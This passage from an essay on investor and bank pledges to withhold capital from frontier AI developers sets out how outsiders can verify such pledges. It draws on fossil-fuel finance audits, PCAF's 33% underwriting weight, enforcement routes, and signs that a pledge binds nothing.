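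Having less cautious owners is a serious problem at companies where shareholders have real influence. It matters less at Anthropic, where the founders keep control no matter who buys the other shares. Such owners could still affect Anthropic informally, for instance by selling their shares if it slowed down, which would lower the value of the stock it uses to pay staff.

The same critics worry that rivals would gain. According to The Business Times' *In Anthropic’s IPO, Goldman and Morgan Stanley slug it out*, on 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic filed its prospectus, Goldman Sachs was the only bank on a $40 billion debt deal for SpaceX's AI expansion, and Meta was preparing to raise up to about $98 billion in stock. If safety-minded investors had refused only Anthropic, its rivals could have kept raising money and buying chips. Zvi concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company won't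 slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to build better AI.

Covering every frontier developer would remove the most obvious unfairness, but some would remain. Alphabet and Meta can pay for much of their AI work from advertising, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend more on outside investors. Withholding capital would therefore hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more, even if one of them had the best safeguards. Developers under financial pressure may also cut back on safety work, much as polluting companies pollute more when they are near bankruptcy.

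The worry about rivals applies only to a pledge large enough to raise a developer's costs noticeably, since a smaller one couldn't shift market share. If other investors replace nearly all the withheld money, as the estimates above suggest for a small group of abstainers, Anthropic loses almost nothing and its rivals gain almost nothing. A critic therefore can't fairly argue both that a pledge is futile and that it will let a less careful company take over the market.

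If investors accept the argument without limits, it would also justify funding any developer that seems slightly more careful than the worst one, however dangerous its work. Money given to the careful developer doesn't take chips away from the others, and it may push them to spend more to keep up.

Which side is right depends on whether the cautious developer behaves differently from its rivals and whether investors can tell. If both are true, a pledge with a conduct test can direct money towards the safer company, and the worry about rivals is a reason to include that test.

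## Checking whether a pledge is kept

To check whether a bank has kept its pledge, an outsider has to find the bank's deals with covered companies since the pledge took effect, work out what the bank did in each one, and compare that with the pledge's wording. This is easy for a large public share sale but sometimes impossible for a private loan.

### Where to look

| Record | What an outsider can learn | What is missing |
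|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | Each underwriter and how much it agreed to buy | Private placements, and bonds sold only to large institutions |
| Credit agreement filed by a listed company | The lenders, the limit and the end date | Often each lender's share; agreements of most private companies |
| Commercial loan database | Loans by groups of banks, and each bank's role | Many loans by a single lender |
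| Underwriting league table | Each bank's yearly total, by value or by fees | Usually the individual deals behind the total |
| Fund manager's holdings report | Listed shares held on one day each quarter | Trades between those days, and stakes in private companies |
| Bond register | Usually only the name of a central depository's nominee | The investors who own the bonds |

Since its IPO, Anthropic has had to file its most important contracts with the SEC, so outsiders can learn more about its borrowing than about OpenAI's. Share ownership is harder to follow. Large investment managers have 45 days after each quarter to report the US-listed shares they held on its last day, so a fund that bought Anthropic shares on 19 November 2026 and sold them before the end of December would not have to report the purchase.

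League tables are useful because banks want to rank high in them. A bank that claims its full share of an offering when advertising to clients can hardly tell campaigners that the offering doesn't count.

Private loans are the largest gap in what outsiders can check. Banking on Climate Chaos' *Research Methodology FAQ* (2026) says that its researchers use Dealogic, Bloomberg, IJGlobal, company reports and the press, but still have less information about loans from a single bank. Loans from private credit funds can be just as hard to find. In the United States, a lender that takes a claim on a company's assets usually files a public notice, which names the borrower and the lender or its agent but need not give the amount. Some listed credit funds also disclose their loans.

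Some of the information needed to check a pledge has to come from the bank, and few institutions volunteer it. The World Benchmarking Alliance assessed 400 of them and found that 15% reported on the fossil-fuel activity they finance, according to Argus Media's *Institutions lack fossil finance phaseout plans* (2026). A pledge should therefore commit the bank to publishing a yearly list of its deals with covered companies. If client confidentiality prevents that, the bank can publish a total and have an outside auditor check it against the loan book.

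Știrile ProTV's *Cele mai mari bănci din lume au finanțat companiile de combustibili fosili* reports that JPMorgan answered the 2026 fossil-fuel figures by saying its own data were more complete and precise than outsiders' estimates. That may well be true, but nobody outside the bank can confirm it without the individual deals. Readers can't recalculate the campaigners' totals either, because the campaigners' data licences forbid them to publish individual transactions. The campaigners do give each bank two weeks to review its figures before publication.

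### Dividing one deal among many banks

Banking on Climate Chaos uses the amount each bank contributed to a deal when that amount is known. Otherwise, it divides the deal's value in proportion to the banks' fees. If the fees are also unknown, it estimates the split from the number of bookrunners, using a method developed by the research firm Profundo.

The estimate starts with the number of other banks divided by the number of bookrunners. This ratio determines how much of the deal the bookrunners share equally, and the other banks divide the rest.

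| Other banks per bookrunner | Bookrunners' portion of a loan | Bookrunners' portion of a share or bond sale |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1/3 | Every bank gets an equal share | Every bank gets an equal share |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 75% | 75% |
| 2/3 to 1.5 | 60% | 75% |
| 1.5 to 3 | 40% | 75% |
| Over 3 | Falls gradually below 40% | Falls gradually below 75% |

SpaceX's $75 billion offering shows how far off the estimate can be. It had 12 other underwriters and ten bookrunners, a ratio of 1.2. The method would assign $5.6 billion to each bookrunner and about $1.6 billion to each of the others. But Goldman Sachs earned about a fifth of the fees, which suggests that its real share was about $15 billion. The coalition would not need the estimate for SpaceX, because the fees are public. In a deal with less disclosure, the estimate could assign the leading bank little more than a third of its real share.

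The coalition then reduces each amount to reflect how much of the company's business is in fossil fuels. If an AI audit did the same and AI brought in a fifth of SpaceX's revenue, a $1 billion bond sale would count as $200 million, even if SpaceX spent all of it on chips. This adjustment is useful for comparing banks, but it shouldn't be used to check a promise not to finance the company at all.

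### Counting underwriting at 33%

Banks that measure the emissions they finance mostly follow the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials (PCAF), an industry body with more than 400 member institutions. PCAF's *Facilitated Emissions* (2023) sets out how a bank should count the shares and bonds it helps to sell:

> Facilitated emissions = (amount credited to the bank ÷ the company's value) × 33% × the company's yearly emissions

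In PCAF's example, a company whose shares and debt are together worth $2 billion emits 1,000 kilotonnes of greenhouse gases a year. It raises $200 million through two lead banks, and each bank's half equals 5% of the company's value. Each bank therefore takes 5% of the emissions, or 50 kilotonnes, and multiplies that by 0.33, so it counts 16.5 kilotonnes. A bank that had lent the company $100 million would count all 50 kilotonnes.

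No such standard exists for AI, but a bank could apply the same weight to dollar amounts. The bank credited with $8.1 billion of Anthropic's share sale would then report about $2.7 billion. Suppose it also holds a tenth of Anthropic's $15 billion credit facility, and Anthropic has drawn none of it.

| Method | Share sale | Undrawn credit facility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking on Climate Chaos | $8.1 billion | $1.5 billion | $9.6 billion |
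| PCAF's 33% weight, applied to dollars | $2.7 billion | Nothing, or up to $1.5 billion | $2.7 billion to $4.2 billion |
| Loans outstanding at the end of the year | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The middle row shows a range because PCAF added an optional method for undrawn loans in December 2025, according to EY (2025).

PCAF justifies the weight by arguing that an arranging bank provides no direct funding and is involved only for days or weeks. It took the number from international banking regulators, who score how much damage a large bank's failure would do. Their 2018 scoring implied that underwriting mattered about a third as much as a bank's total exposures, and a later version implied about a sixth. PCAF chose the higher figure. It acknowledges that the regulators were measuring risk to the financial system, which has little to do with how much a bank helps a polluter raise money.

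The choice was also a compromise. GlobalCapital's *Banks have blown their cover* reports that NatWest and Wells Fargo were willing to count 100% of the emissions, that other banks pushed for 17%, and that most of PCAF's working group voted for 33%. The banks that wanted to count a smaller share said they had less control over companies selling securities than over borrowers. They also objected that the investors who bought the securities would report the same emissions, and that counting all of them would make the banks' capital-markets figures much larger than their lending figures.

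GlobalCapital rejects all three arguments. It says a company needs its banks' goodwill whichever service it is buying. Investors still report their holdings in full, so a 33% weight does not remove the double counting. It dismisses the third argument as a complaint that the true figure looks bad. GlobalCapital proposes that banks report underwriting at full value under a separate heading.

Reporting lending and underwriting under separate headings would keep them distinct without a discount. The standard already requires separate reporting and also lets banks publish the unweighted figure.

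The standard also discounts underwriting twice for its short duration. A bank applies the 33% weight to a share sale and counts it only in the year it happens, while a lender counts a loan every year until the borrower repays it. Over five years, an $8.1 billion loan would count about 15 times as much as a share sale of the same size, even though the company keeps the money from the shares permanently.

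The PCAF standard leaves out merger advice, the lower-ranking banks in an offering, and securities backed by pools of assets, which could include some data-centre debt. It covers a bank's work in arranging a sale but not any guarantee the bank gives. In Anthropic's IPO, the banks gave such a guarantee for the whole $81.3 billion.

A bank that promised not to underwrite breaks its promise by taking any part in a sale, whatever weight the sale is given. But if bond sales are counted at one-third of their value, a bank that promised only to reduce its AI finance could replace a $3 billion loan with a $3 billion bond sale and report $1 billion instead of $3 billion, while the developer received just as much money. A reduction pledge should therefore use unweighted amounts.

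### What the campaign groups' audits find

Urgewald tracks loans and underwriting for thermal coal companies, from mines to power plants. Its 2026 report covers 744 commercial banks, which provided $467 billion of this financing between 2022 and 2025, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Coal bank financing holds near $117 billion despite pledges*. The yearly total rose only slightly, from $114 billion in 2022 to $118 billion in 2025 (Valori's *Sul carbone le banche si dividono*).

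Within the total, coal finance differed widely between countries. Banks based in the EU cut their yearly coal finance by 46%, to $2.6 billion, while American banks increased theirs by 23%, to $16.7 billion. Chinese banks supplied 62% of the money over the four years, nearly all of it to Chinese companies. Coal finance fell by 88% in Malaysia, where four of the largest lenders had adopted coal restrictions between 2020 and 2022. The timing suggests that those policies worked, but based on these figures alone, a fall in demand for loans could also explain the drop.

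An audit of amounts can show that a bank finances coal without showing that it broke a pledge. In November 2025, a group of banks led by JPMorgan and including Bank of America and Wells Fargo renewed a $1.1 billion credit line for Consumers Energy, which owns an old coal plant in Michigan. In July, Stand.earth had reported that Citi was the only American bank still publicly committed to phasing out coal finance, so these three banks had no such commitment to break. HSBC more than doubled its yearly coal finance to $414 million, but its policy phases out coal over many years, so establishing a breach would require checking each deal against the policy.

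The Philippine research group CEED compared banks' coal policies with their deals in its *Fossil Fuel Divestment Scorecard 2026*. Nine of the 14 banks it tracked had policies restricting coal, and six of those nine took part in coal deals in 2025. The policies still allowed most of this business, mainly because they didn't mention refinancing or the financing of investment subsidiaries.

Reclaim Finance's *Banking on Business as Usual* (2026) compares bank financing for fossil fuels with bank financing for renewable power, grids and storage. Between 2021 and 2025, the 65 largest banks provided $4,184 billion for fossil fuels and $2,497 billion for the alternatives, or about 60 cents for every fossil-fuel dollar. European banks provided slightly more for the alternatives than for fossil fuels, while American and Canadian banks provided 32 cents for the alternatives per fossil-fuel dollar.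 Reclaim Finance wants banks to provide six dollars for the alternatives per fossil-fuel dollar by 2030 and to publish their ratio every year.

The ratio of clean-energy finance to fossil-fuel finance is a poor test of a pledge to withhold capital, because a bank can improve it by financing more solar farms without refusing any coal company. An equivalent for AI, such as the ratio of finance for safety research to finance for frontier developers, would have the same flaw.

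Academic auditors read the policies themselves. The TPI Centre at the London School of Economics scores banks on 77 questions. Its *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025) reports that no bank had promised to end all its activities, on and off its balance sheet, dedicated to new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity.

### Who can make a bank keep its word

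A public pledge is usually not a contract, so an outsider can rarely sue a bank just for breaking it. Shareholders have the most direct influence, and can vote against directors when a bank drops its promises. *Director Voting Research Note JPMorgan Chase* (2026) connects JPMorgan's removal of climate policies with its growing fossil-fuel finance, which rose 39% in 2024 to $53.4 billion. Such votes seldom unseat anyone at a large bank. Requests for information have worked better. In 2024 JPMorgan and Citigroup agreed to publish a ratio of clean-energy to fossil-fuel finance after New York City's pension funds filed shareholder proposals. Shareholders could file similar proposals asking for a list of AI deals.

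Regulators can act when a pledge misleads customers or investors. In 2024 an Australian court fined the pension provider Mercer A$11.3 million because investment options that it advertised as excluding fossil fuels, alcohol and gambling held shares in dozens of companies in those industries. The regulator could prove the case by comparing the advertised exclusions with the list of holdings. In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority, which regulates advertising but not lending, banned two HSBC posters in 2022 because they promoted the bank's green finance without mentioning its finance for heavy emitters.

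These cases concerned misleading statements, which limits their use. A bank that openly withdraws its AI pledge before its next deal has probably misled nobody, and a promise to "finance AI responsibly" is too vague for a regulator to prove false.

Depositors and other clients can take their business elsewhere. In 2024 the University of Cambridge led a group of British universities that asked banks and fund managers for deposit accounts and cash funds that would not finance fossil-fuel expansion. Even a large group of universities supplies only a small share of a big bank's deposits, so the bank would lose little if they left. But the group was buying a product, and a buyer can write the exclusion into the contract, require regular reports, and reserve the right to withdraw its money without penalty if the bank breaks the terms.

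A pension fund may have influence over a bank as a shareholder, a buyer of its bonds and a client. AkademikerPension, the Danish fund that excluded SpaceX, has pressed Danske Bank over its fossil-fuel finance. It could put similar questions to any bank that sells AI developers' securities.

### Signs that a pledge binds nothing

The first step is to see which activities the pledge lists. If a bank promises not to "support" reckless AI development but names neither lending nor underwriting, no record of a deal can prove a breach. A pledge that covers much less than its headline suggests is nearly as bad. Deutsche Bank, for example, has a target for cutting emissions from its oil and gas business. According to taz's *Geld für Öl, Gas und Kohle*, the campaign groups' 2026 report *Banking on Climate Chaos* criticizes the target for covering lending but not underwriting, and extraction but not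 pipelines. The bank rejected the criticism and said it had been reducing its business in carbon-intensive sectors since 2016.

A promise to reduce finance also needs a baseline, meaning a starting amount, a year and a method of counting. Even careful researchers revise their figures, and a bank that can choose between old and revised figures can make a small increase look like a cut. The campaigners' 2025 report put bank finance for fossil fuels in 2024 at $869 billion. Their 2026 report gave $906 billion for 2025 and called it an increase of $64 billion, which implies they had lowered the 2024 figure to about $842 billion. Comparing the two headline totals gives an increase of only $37 billion.

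Unpublished exceptions are another bad sign, because outsiders can't tell them from breaches. When a covered company's prospectus names the bank, the bank can say that a committee approved the deal under the policy. The bank should publish each exception soon after the deal, with the amount and the reason.

Saving a dated copy of the pledge on the day the bank announces it also helps, because a bank can edit a policy on its website without telling anyone. Common Dreams reports that banks removed or weakened exclusions throughout 2025 and the first half of 2026.

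Readers can quickly test a pledge by applying it to past deals. For AI, four from 2026 would be enough: Anthropic's share sale, its $15 billion credit facility, the $63 billion vehicle for its chips, and SpaceX's bond sale. If the bank could have taken part in all four under its pledge, the pledge would not have kept any capital from Anthropic or SpaceX in those deals.
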